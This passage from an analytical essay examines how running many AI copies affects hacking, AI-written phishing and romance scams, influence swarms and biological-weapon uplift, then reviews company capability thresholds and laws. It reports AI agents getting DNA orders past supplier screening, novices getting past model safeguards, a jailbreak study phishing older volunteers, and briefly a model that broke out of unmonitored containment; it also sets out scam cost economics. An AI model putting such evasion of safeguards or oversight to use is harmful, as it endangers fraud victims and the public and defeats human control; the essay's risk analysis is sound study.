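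Defenders can also reduce the 20 directly by removing features that outsiders can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for features to remove in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

### The weakest program and the long run

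Irregular's objection that attackers can choose the weakest point matters more when the example is extended to several programs. If each side does 500 runs and the defender repairs everything it finds, a single program has a 12% chance of having a usable vulnerability. A company that relies on ten such programs has a 73% chance of having at least one. Another 500 runs per program by each side would cut that to about 1%, so the attackers' choice of target delays the defenders' advantage without removing it. But if the company never searches one of the ten programs, the attacker can expect to find nearly all 20 vulnerabilities there.

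Schneier accepts much of this. He expects new software to favour defenders, because developers will find and fix vulnerabilities before release. He is less confident about old software and internet-connected devices, many of which have no security team and some of which cannot be updated. Anthropic also expects hacking to become much less common, but only after a dangerous period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly. Anthropic sells the models that both sides would use, but its forecast is reasonable for browsers and other software whose makers can fix it and send users updates. Irregular's argument is much stronger for a router that nobody maintains, and running more copies to defend it would change little.

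Knowing whether repeated searches of the same code, with better models, find fewer and fewer serious vulnerabilities would help decide how far each side is right. The evidence from curl is mixed so far. Mythos found only one minor vulnerability there, which suggested that few were left, but Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that curl later disclosed a batch of 18, including the one Mythos found and six that AISLE had found.

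Researchers would also need to record, for each vulnerability, when someone found it, when a patch appeared, when users installed it and when attacks began. The median installation time would not be enough, because it could fall sharply while the slowest tenth of organisations remained exposed, and Irregular expects attackers to choose those organisations. If Anthropic and Schneier are right, a growing share of even the slowest organisations should install patches before attacks begin.

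Current figures on how soon vulnerabilities are exploited after publication seem to conflict. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those used in real attacks. The median delay between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and about 23% were exploited within a week. The security company Rapid7 put the share exploited within a week at 71% in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers may have become much faster, or the two samples may simply differ, since Heaton's sample also covers years of older vulnerabilities.

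Garrity found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic (0.45%), and took this as evidence against the danger. It is too early to tell, because most of the 442 had been public for less than Heaton's median delay of 272 days. The number would also be low if defenders had repaired the most dangerous vulnerabilities in time.

To show whom defenders' copies protect, records of breaches would need to separate victims by size and by how the attacker got in. According to Axios, at least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability. If the share of attacks that exploit vulnerabilities falls at large companies but not at small ones, defenders' copies are mainly protecting companies that have the resources to act on the results. Fixing every vulnerability would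 still leave the other three-quarters of attacks on the smaller companies. Schneier expects attackers who run short of vulnerabilities to rely more on stolen passwords and on deceiving people.

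## Fraud and propaganda: when more messages bring more victims

Running many copies of an AI model should help scammers a great deal. A software patch can't stop a scam that persuades someone to send money, and scammers lose little when a message fails because they can send another to someone else. Extra copies would perhaps help propagandists too, since they also want to reach as many people as possible. The evidence mostly supports this prediction for fraud, up to a point, but much less for propaganda.

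### Mass attacks and personal ones

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why so few of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to fall victim each year, when many neglected even basic security. He explained this through the economics of attacks. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk, gives the example of a spammer who already has the equipment and pays barely more to send ten million emails than five million.

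A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people. To make up for that, the attacker needs victims worth much more than average, and these are rare. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans had above-average wealth. Most people therefore never experience most kinds of attack.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also from Microsoft, gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who learned dogs' names would get into the occasional account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

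### An experiment with 101 people

AI can now do that kind of research cheaply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested it on spear phishing, deceptive messages tailored to one person. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and had given their affiliation and field of work. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and sent each an email with a link.

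In the control group, which received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% both for an email written by human experts and for emails that AI researched and wrote alone. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

For the automated emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the profile into an email. For example, a researcher might get an invitation to collaborate on the subject of their latest paper. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The same work took a person about 34 minutes per target, while the AI did it for about four cents.

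None of the AI-written emails in the 2024 study needed changes to make them credible or relevant, whereas three-quarters had in a similar study a year earlier. Better models had removed the need for a person to check each email, which made it cheap to send large numbers of them.

Each group had only about 25 people, so AI and human experts could differ considerably in effectiveness despite their equal click rates. Participants had also given the AI clues that a stranger might have to find. But only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity during the study, so the click rate among people who read their email may have been higher.

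### What changes when a personal message costs five cents

We can update Herley's argument with Heiding and colleagues' cost estimates. They assumed that a successful scam earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing, because they found no credible figure for scams. In the table, the scammer's time costs $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, and each email costs an extra cent for new web domains, which scammers need to get past spam filters.

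| | Generic email | Tailored by a person | Tailored by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per recipient | $0.01 | $2.75 | $0.05 |
| Click rate | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Expected income per recipient | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Expected profit per recipient | $0.36 | −$1.01 | $1.67 |
| Income per victim needed to break even | $4 | $216 | $4 |

The first column assumes that a spammer writes one email and sends it to everyone, whereas Heiding and colleagues counted 15 minutes of work for each email. The column probably overstates how well generic spam works, because they had reworked their control email until it got past spam filters.

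With AI, a scammer can get the click rate of a targeted attack at nearly the cost of a mass one. Tailoring an email by hand takes half an hour, and the scammer needs to earn at least $216 per victim to make that worthwhile. With AI, the email costs five cents and $4 per victim is enough, which makes it profitable to target many people who weren't worth the time before.

The table exaggerates AI's advantage over human experts in one respect. The experts in the experiment wrote a single email, about research jobs, and sent it to everyone in their group. Half an hour's work spread over 25 recipients costs only 12 cents per recipient. AI has the advantage when recipients differ too much for one email to suit them all.

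The scammer also has to build the software that runs the copies, which Heiding and colleagues estimated would cost about $16,000. Assuming a minute of human time per email, they estimated that a scammer would need to target about 10,200 people to recover that cost.

A good filter could make AI-written phishing unprofitable. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for suspicious emails, it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. If email providers matched that, the expected income from an AI-written email would fall from $1.72 to slightly under five cents, which is less than it costs to send. Running more copies would then increase the scammer's losses. But the test included just 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 15%, which would make a filter useless. Attackers can also test an email against the same models and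 rewrite it until it passes.

### From clicks to losses

Click rates vary widely with the audience and the email. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers, which works out to 4.5% of the emails. The emails came from templates and used no research on individual recipients, which may partly explain the difference from 54%.

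One of the twelve, a retired physician aged 85, had recently fallen for a real scam but lost nothing because the bank declined the payment. A click is only an early step towards a loss. Researchers rarely measure the later steps, because actually deceiving people is unethical. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate how suspicious its AI-written emails looked, and cites ethical concerns for not testing the emails on the people they targeted.

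Crime reports are better evidence of harm, though they give little detail about how the criminals worked. The FBI first counted crimes involving AI in its 2025 figures. It received over 22,000 complaints about these crimes, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime, a total given in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

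Total losses rose by $4.3 billion from 2024. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them.

Complaints rose by 17% in the same year and the average loss by about 7%, so most of the increase in total losses came from additional cases. This fits the idea that fraud is growing through volume, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth. People may also have become more willing to report fraud.

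About 70% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. These scams often take weeks of conversation, so they depend on more than the price of sending an email.

### Who takes the money

Romance-baiting scams combine a false relationship with a false investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust over text messages, then had to hand them to senior staff. The remaining 13% persuaded victims to invest, laundered the money and ran the organisation.

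AI could probably do most of the work of the 87%. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. The volunteers trusted the agent more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is tiny, and agreeing to a stranger's request in a study is very different from handing over savings.

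Cheap conversation would also make more people worth pursuing. At present, workers drop people who seem to have little money or interest, because building trust takes so much labour. Herley's argument applies here too, since a syndicate whose agents can chat for almost nothing has much less reason to be selective.

But the conversations are only useful if someone can turn them into money. If agents did all the chatting and the whole division of 300 moved to the work that 13% do now, it could handle roughly eight times as many victims. Beyond that, extra copies would produce trusting victims faster than the staff could exploit them. The limit might be somewhat higher because senior staff would no longer supervise hundreds of workers. It would rise much further if AI also took over the final stage.

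That may be starting to happen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the victims. Human "mentors" later used ChatGPT to write messages pressing them for ever larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. They found many of their victims through paid advertisements, and running more copies of a model does not reduce that cost.

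Filters help less here than with email. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, and none of the filters flagged any of them. Such a conversation looks like friendship until someone mentions an investment. A bank that questions an unusual transfer has a better chance of stopping the scam, however many copies of the model took part.

### Ten accounts with one owner

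Propaganda can also use numbers to make an opinion look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about "swarms" of AI personas, invented people with lasting identities and memories who pursue a shared goal with little human oversight. The personas vary what they write and adapt to the replies they get. People judge what to believe partly by what others around them seem to believe, so a swarm can influence them by making one operator's view look like the separate conclusions of many strangers.

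A cleverer model can't easily replace many accounts here. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes that each stranger commenting on such claims is right 60% of the time. One endorsement should raise the reader's confidence to 60%, and ten independent endorsements should raise it to 98%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they deserve no more weight than one, but the reader doesn't know that. A single account impressive enough that the reader believes it is right 80% of the time would raise confidence only to 80%.

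The operator needs many personas, which one copy could write in turn. Running many copies becomes useful when the personas have to hold conversations at the same time. The model also has to be good enough to keep the personas distinct, because copies of one model tend to behave alike and platforms find coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence.

Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a forecast. Their example of the older method is Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which people ran the accounts. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues partly blame the slowness and expense of human operators, limits that AI would remove.

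### Is attention the real limit?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) give a reason to doubt that explanation. They argue that demand and reading time limit how much misinformation people consume, so a larger supply from AI should change little. False stories are already easy to make and find, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small, active group with strong partisan views or low trust in institutions seeks it out.

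They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved misinformation. Because reliable news is far more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. They think the main obstacle to personally tailored misinformation is the cost of reaching people, which better writing does not lower.

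This is a strong argument against worrying about the number of false articles, but a weaker one against worrying about swarms, which try to change how many people seem to hold an opinion. A swarm can also join conversations people are already having, so it doesn't need them to look for misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative. The romance-baiting experiment makes that idea less speculative.

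Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that AI had not had the outsized effects many people predicted. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, discuss the risks in Africa, where that evidence may be a poor guide.

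### How far real campaigns reached

Recent campaigns provide a partial test. OpenAI rates most of the campaigns it uncovers on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform without spreading) to 6. The table adds two later OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

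| Campaign and likely origin | Reported | Measured reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Japan's prime minister (China) | February 2026 | At most 4 views per video and 108 per meme | Not given |
| Comments on US data centres and tariffs (China) | June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| A supposed institute promoting Russia (Russia) | August 2026 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
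| Posts for the Rybar network (Russia) | February 2026 | 57 to over 150,000 views per post | High 3 |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader (several countries) | February 2026 | Under 10 reactions to a typical Facebook post, articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| Articles on African politics (Russia) | February 2026 | One page with 3,000 followers, articles on African news sites | Low 4 |

The Rybar posts come closest to a controlled comparison. One prompt produced seven short posts, and six of them appeared on different accounts on X. The post on an account with more than 600,000 followers got the most views, over 150,000, while the post on an account with 827 followers got the fewest, 57. To match the larger account's views, the operator would have needed about 2,600 accounts like the smaller one, each reaching different people.

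The two campaigns with the highest ratings earned them by placing articles on news websites. The African campaign invented an academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles. This one believable author did more for the campaign than its social media pages did. The campaign about the alleged cult leader had instructions to post 20 times a day from each false account, but most of its Facebook posts drew almost no response.

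The results support Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about quantity. They are much weaker evidence against the threat from swarms, because none of the campaigns clearly met Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm. In most of them, people asked ChatGPT for batches of comments and posted them from accounts with little history. OpenAI can also report only what it detects, and a swarm that passed for real people would be the hardest kind to detect. View counts also do not show whether anyone changed their mind.

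Low response rates hurt a propagandist much more than a scammer. At five cents per email and $136 per victim, a scam makes money if one recipient in 2,700 pays. A political campaign that persuades one person in 2,700 usually doesn't change the result unless the vote is extremely close.

### Harm without an audience

Some uses of false accounts do not depend on public attention. A journalist or dissident who gets thousands of abusive messages may withdraw from public life even if nobody else reads them. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to make such harassment cheap and hard to distinguish from real anger.

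China's campaigns against its critics already rely on large numbers of accounts and complaints. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user claimed that operators had provoked one critic into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. The user also claimed that they had made dozens of accounts imitating the critic's, so that people searching for the real one would find the copies. X had restricted the critic's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If the complaints triggered X's automated moderation, the operators did not need to persuade the public.

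AI models may be another such audience. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its purpose appears to be getting those articles into the training data for new models. Human attention does not limit such a campaign, but developers can limit it by removing duplicates and unreliable websites before training.

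## Biological weapons: when physical work limits what copies add

Hackers and scammers can do most of their work on computers. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs living material, laboratory equipment and hands-on skill, and running more copies of an AI model provides none of these. One attacker therefore gains less from extra copies in biology than in hacking. The number of people with access matters separately, because each new user is another person who could do the physical work, and a single success could be catastrophic.

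### One pair of hands

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that hacking takes place online, whereas progress in biology depends on access to materials and laboratories. CSIS accepts that AI can give sophisticated advice about laboratory work but says it cannot yet replace the materials or the experiments. Much of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People learn this by practice and find it hard to put into words, so somebody still has to acquire the skill, however many copies of a model can describe it.

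Mistakes also take longer to discover in biology. An attacker writing a software exploit can quickly check whether each attempt works, so a thousand failures waste little time. A biological test is often an experiment that lasts days or weeks, and an error in an early step may not show until a later step fails.

Suppose one attempt at a difficult step takes three weeks and has a 1% chance of working. A person working on one attempt at a time can make 17 a year, which gives a 16% chance of at least one success. The 300 attempts needed for a 95% chance would take 17 years. Helpers and more equipment would shorten the time, but they cost money and make it more likely that someone notices.

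Extra copies could still help by suggesting better attempts, which would raise the 1%. That works only if the copies have different ideas. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that both expert and generalist testers found the model rarely produced novel ideas and kept "converging on the same design regardless of prompting".

### How much AI has helped novices

Researchers call the extra help that a person gets from AI "uplift", and early studies measured it through written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, had 15 teams play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Walsh (2024) warned against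 treating this as conclusive because the study had serious limitations. With 15 teams, the study could detect only a large difference, and the models it tested are now long out of date.

More recent studies of computer-based work have found large effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, the novices with AI beat experts who worked without it.

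The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably limiting the models' performance. For work done entirely on a computer, an attacker might get better results by leaving more of it to agents. Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. The study supports their conclusion about knowledge, but no participant had to carry out an experiment.

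In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease.

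Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4.

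Part of the problem was that the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

In the trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more computing doesn't help with lab work, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

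The result surprised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity and virology experts. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

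Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they did not test specialised biology tools or automated equipment, and they caution against using their result as a worst case. One of the people who ran the trial adds, in a METR post (2026), that four leading models came out during it. The trial tested only what novices can do. Testing whether AI helps expert teams with new designs would be much harder, and METR wants researchers to begin piloting such trials now.

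### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 reaches the lower threshold and treats the model as though it does. Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach the higher one.

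Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, where human experts averaged 0.22. But biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Testers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that the model had guessed. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A novice might discover an error only when a laboratory experiment failed.

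*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the next version, released in November. Teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. For an earlier model, Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. If the newer estimate is right, the model cut three weeks of desk work to two days. But the plans still had serious practical problems, and none has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

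A group that already has a laboratory and trained staff could gain more than a novice, because it can test and correct the model's plans. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". There are far fewer such groups than ordinary users.

Other developers' evidence can be weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether its new model, Beam, helps novices plan better than Kimi K3 does. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance. Kimi K3 is still a sensible comparison, because anyone with the hardware can already run it, so a new model adds to the danger only if it is more helpful or easier to get.

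### When agents design and machines do the experiments

Concern about running many copies in biology starts with the parts of the work that AI agents can already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, getting orders past DNA suppliers' safety screening and laboratory-automation tasks. In Anthropic's similar test of getting past screening, however, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten target pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that a good score means a design would work.

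Such comparisons usually limit the human's time. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave biologists with a doctorate or similar experience up to five hours per task and ran each AI model ten times. These tests show that agents can do a specialist's computer work quickly, but not that the resulting designs or instructions would work in a laboratory.

In a project described by CSIS, researchers used AI to generate thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. More copies could have generated ten times as many designs, but the laboratory would still have tested about 300. Extra designs help only if the software can identify which ones are worth testing. The project also needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it is better evidence of what a well-equipped team can do than of what a lone attacker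 can do.

Automated laboratories could make extra copies much more useful. If a project takes 10 weeks of computer work followed by 40 weeks of experiments, unlimited copies that finished the computer work instantly would shorten it by only a fifth, from 50 weeks to 40. If automation cut the experiments to 10 weeks, the same copies would shorten the project by half, from 20 weeks to 10.

Some physical limit would remain, because machines also need materials and an owner. An outside laboratory could check its customers, much as AI companies monitor accounts. CSIS recommends screening both DNA customers and the sequences they order, but the US government's update to its screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

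### One user in ten million

The evidence so far concerns how much AI helps one person or team, but the danger also depends on how many people get that help. Suppose one user in ten million would attempt a biological attack, and each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If the number of users grows from 10 million to 1 billion, the expected number of attempts rises from 1 to 100 and the expected number of successes from 0.001 to 0.1, even if the model is no more helpful than before.

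| Users | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one success | The same, if a better model doubles each attempt's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 million | 10 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 9.5% | 18% |

In this example, a hundredfold increase in users matters far more than a doubling of the model's helpfulness. One attacker running 100 copies would not have the same effect, because that attacker would still be one person working in one laboratory.

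The example assumes that these people try only because they have access to AI. If all 100 would have tried anyway, with the same chance of success, AI would add no risk, however many of them used it. If they would have tried anyway but AI doubles their chance of success from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, it accounts for half of the expected successes.

It also assumes that new users resemble earlier ones. Early users may be more technically skilled, so later attempts would fail more often. And it treats attempts as independent, though people who consult the same model could all fail because of the same mistake. A better model that corrected the mistake would raise all their chances at once.

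Safeguards can prevent many of a model's users from getting dangerous help with biology. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone but has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. If the safeguards worked perfectly, even a billion Fable users would add no dangerous access. In practice, a count of people with dangerous access has to include everyone who can get around the safeguards.

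Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The example's rate of one in ten million applies to people rather than chats, and each contractor may have had thousands of chats. If 100,000 contractors were involved, the expected number of attempts would be only 0.01.

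Nobody knows the real rate, but at least some people do seek help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reports that this included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. Asking a model for help with a weapon is still far from building one, and a company can count only the requests it detects.

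A low success rate is also less reassuring for biological weapons than for other kinds of misuse. The Cairn hacker's failures limited the damage, because each shop that kept the agents out meant one fewer victim. If 99 people fail to make a biological weapon and the hundredth starts an epidemic, the 99 failures do not make the epidemic any smaller. As with Heelan's 100 failed runs of Sonnet 3.5, a hundred failures in a row would not rule out a success rate of almost 3%. At that rate, another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

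## What company policies and laws measure

The danger from a model depends partly on how many people use it and how many copies they run, but the rules for releasing models are mostly based on what one copy can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and lists safeguards for models that reach them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

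### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them, and one concerns the automation of research. The sabotage threshold accounts for usage by covering systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. Cost appears only in the research threshold, under which Anthropic would consider its research automated if models could replace all its researchers at "competitive costs", meaning within a factor of five.

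None of the four thresholds depends on the number of users, runs or attacks. The table also has no threshold for hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts more emphasis on volume. A model reaches the High level for hacking if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it is worried that such a model would greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. But the threshold still depends on what the model can do, and OpenAI gives no number of attacks that would trigger it.

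The Critical level depends only on skill. A model reaches it if it can develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI considers scale and cost earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm could not already happen "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without advanced AI.

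Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on "capability levels". In April the company added Tracked Capability Levels to its existing Critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers this an improvement but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google addresses scale through safeguards such as account enforcement and trusted access, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers separately from its assessment of the model's capabilities.

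Basing thresholds on capability makes sense because a company can test a model before release but learns how people use it only afterwards. But these thresholds can miss growth in the volume of attacks when capability stays the same. The Cairn hacker spent about $4 per site and breached roughly 8% of the shops. If the price of tokens fell by nine-tenths, the same $5,000 would pay for attacks on about 12,500 shops and produce 1,000 breaches instead of 100. Anthropic's policy requires a separate risk analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, so a price cut would not trigger one. The general risk report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months could cover a price cut, but the policy doesn't require that.

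Safeguards tied to a model's capability also depend on estimating that capability correctly. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

### What the laws count

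The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. Most of these criteria are properties of the model, such as its size, training data and benchmark results.

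Two of the criteria concern how many users a model has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission can also consider the number of registered end users. This is the clearest use of deployment scale in any of these rules, but it measures the number of users rather than the number of copies running. An attacker running 1,200 agents from one account would add only one user to the total, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may not register with anybody.

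California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is a rough measure of deployment scale, since a company with more customers usually earns more. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is less suited to harm spread across many incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the California and EU laws, uses a similar definition, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident".

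A threshold for single incidents can miss fraud spread across many victims. The FBI counted $893 million in losses from AI-related crime in 2025, close to California's threshold, but they came from more than 22,000 complaints averaging about $40,000 each. It is also debatable whether a campaign against 1,200 online shops counts as one incident or 1,200.

OpenAI's framework for these laws allows for scale in a few places. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may later get more out of it. This is sensible, since results vary so much with the token budget. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand for propaganda and other manipulation, whose reach depends on accounts and audiences as well as on the model. For hacking, however, the framework lists "coordinated campaigns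 affecting multiple organizations" among its examples for the lowest of three risk tiers, so a model that only assists with known methods can stay in that tier however many organisations the campaign hits.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger if an attacker can make up for less training by using more computing to run it. In the analysis for Forethought cited earlier, Toby Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in the computing used to run a model improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training computing. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computing would perform like one trained with roughly 6 × 10^26, although its training computing is below both legal thresholds.

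Ord acknowledges that many current methods stop improving however much computing is added, though OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off in the British tests. The loophole is therefore probably narrower than the rule of thumb suggests, especially for weak models. Closing it would still be difficult, because a threshold that included the computing used to run a model would have to identify dangerous uses, not just dangerous models as a training threshold does, and one model can have millions of users.

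### Chips as a limit on copies

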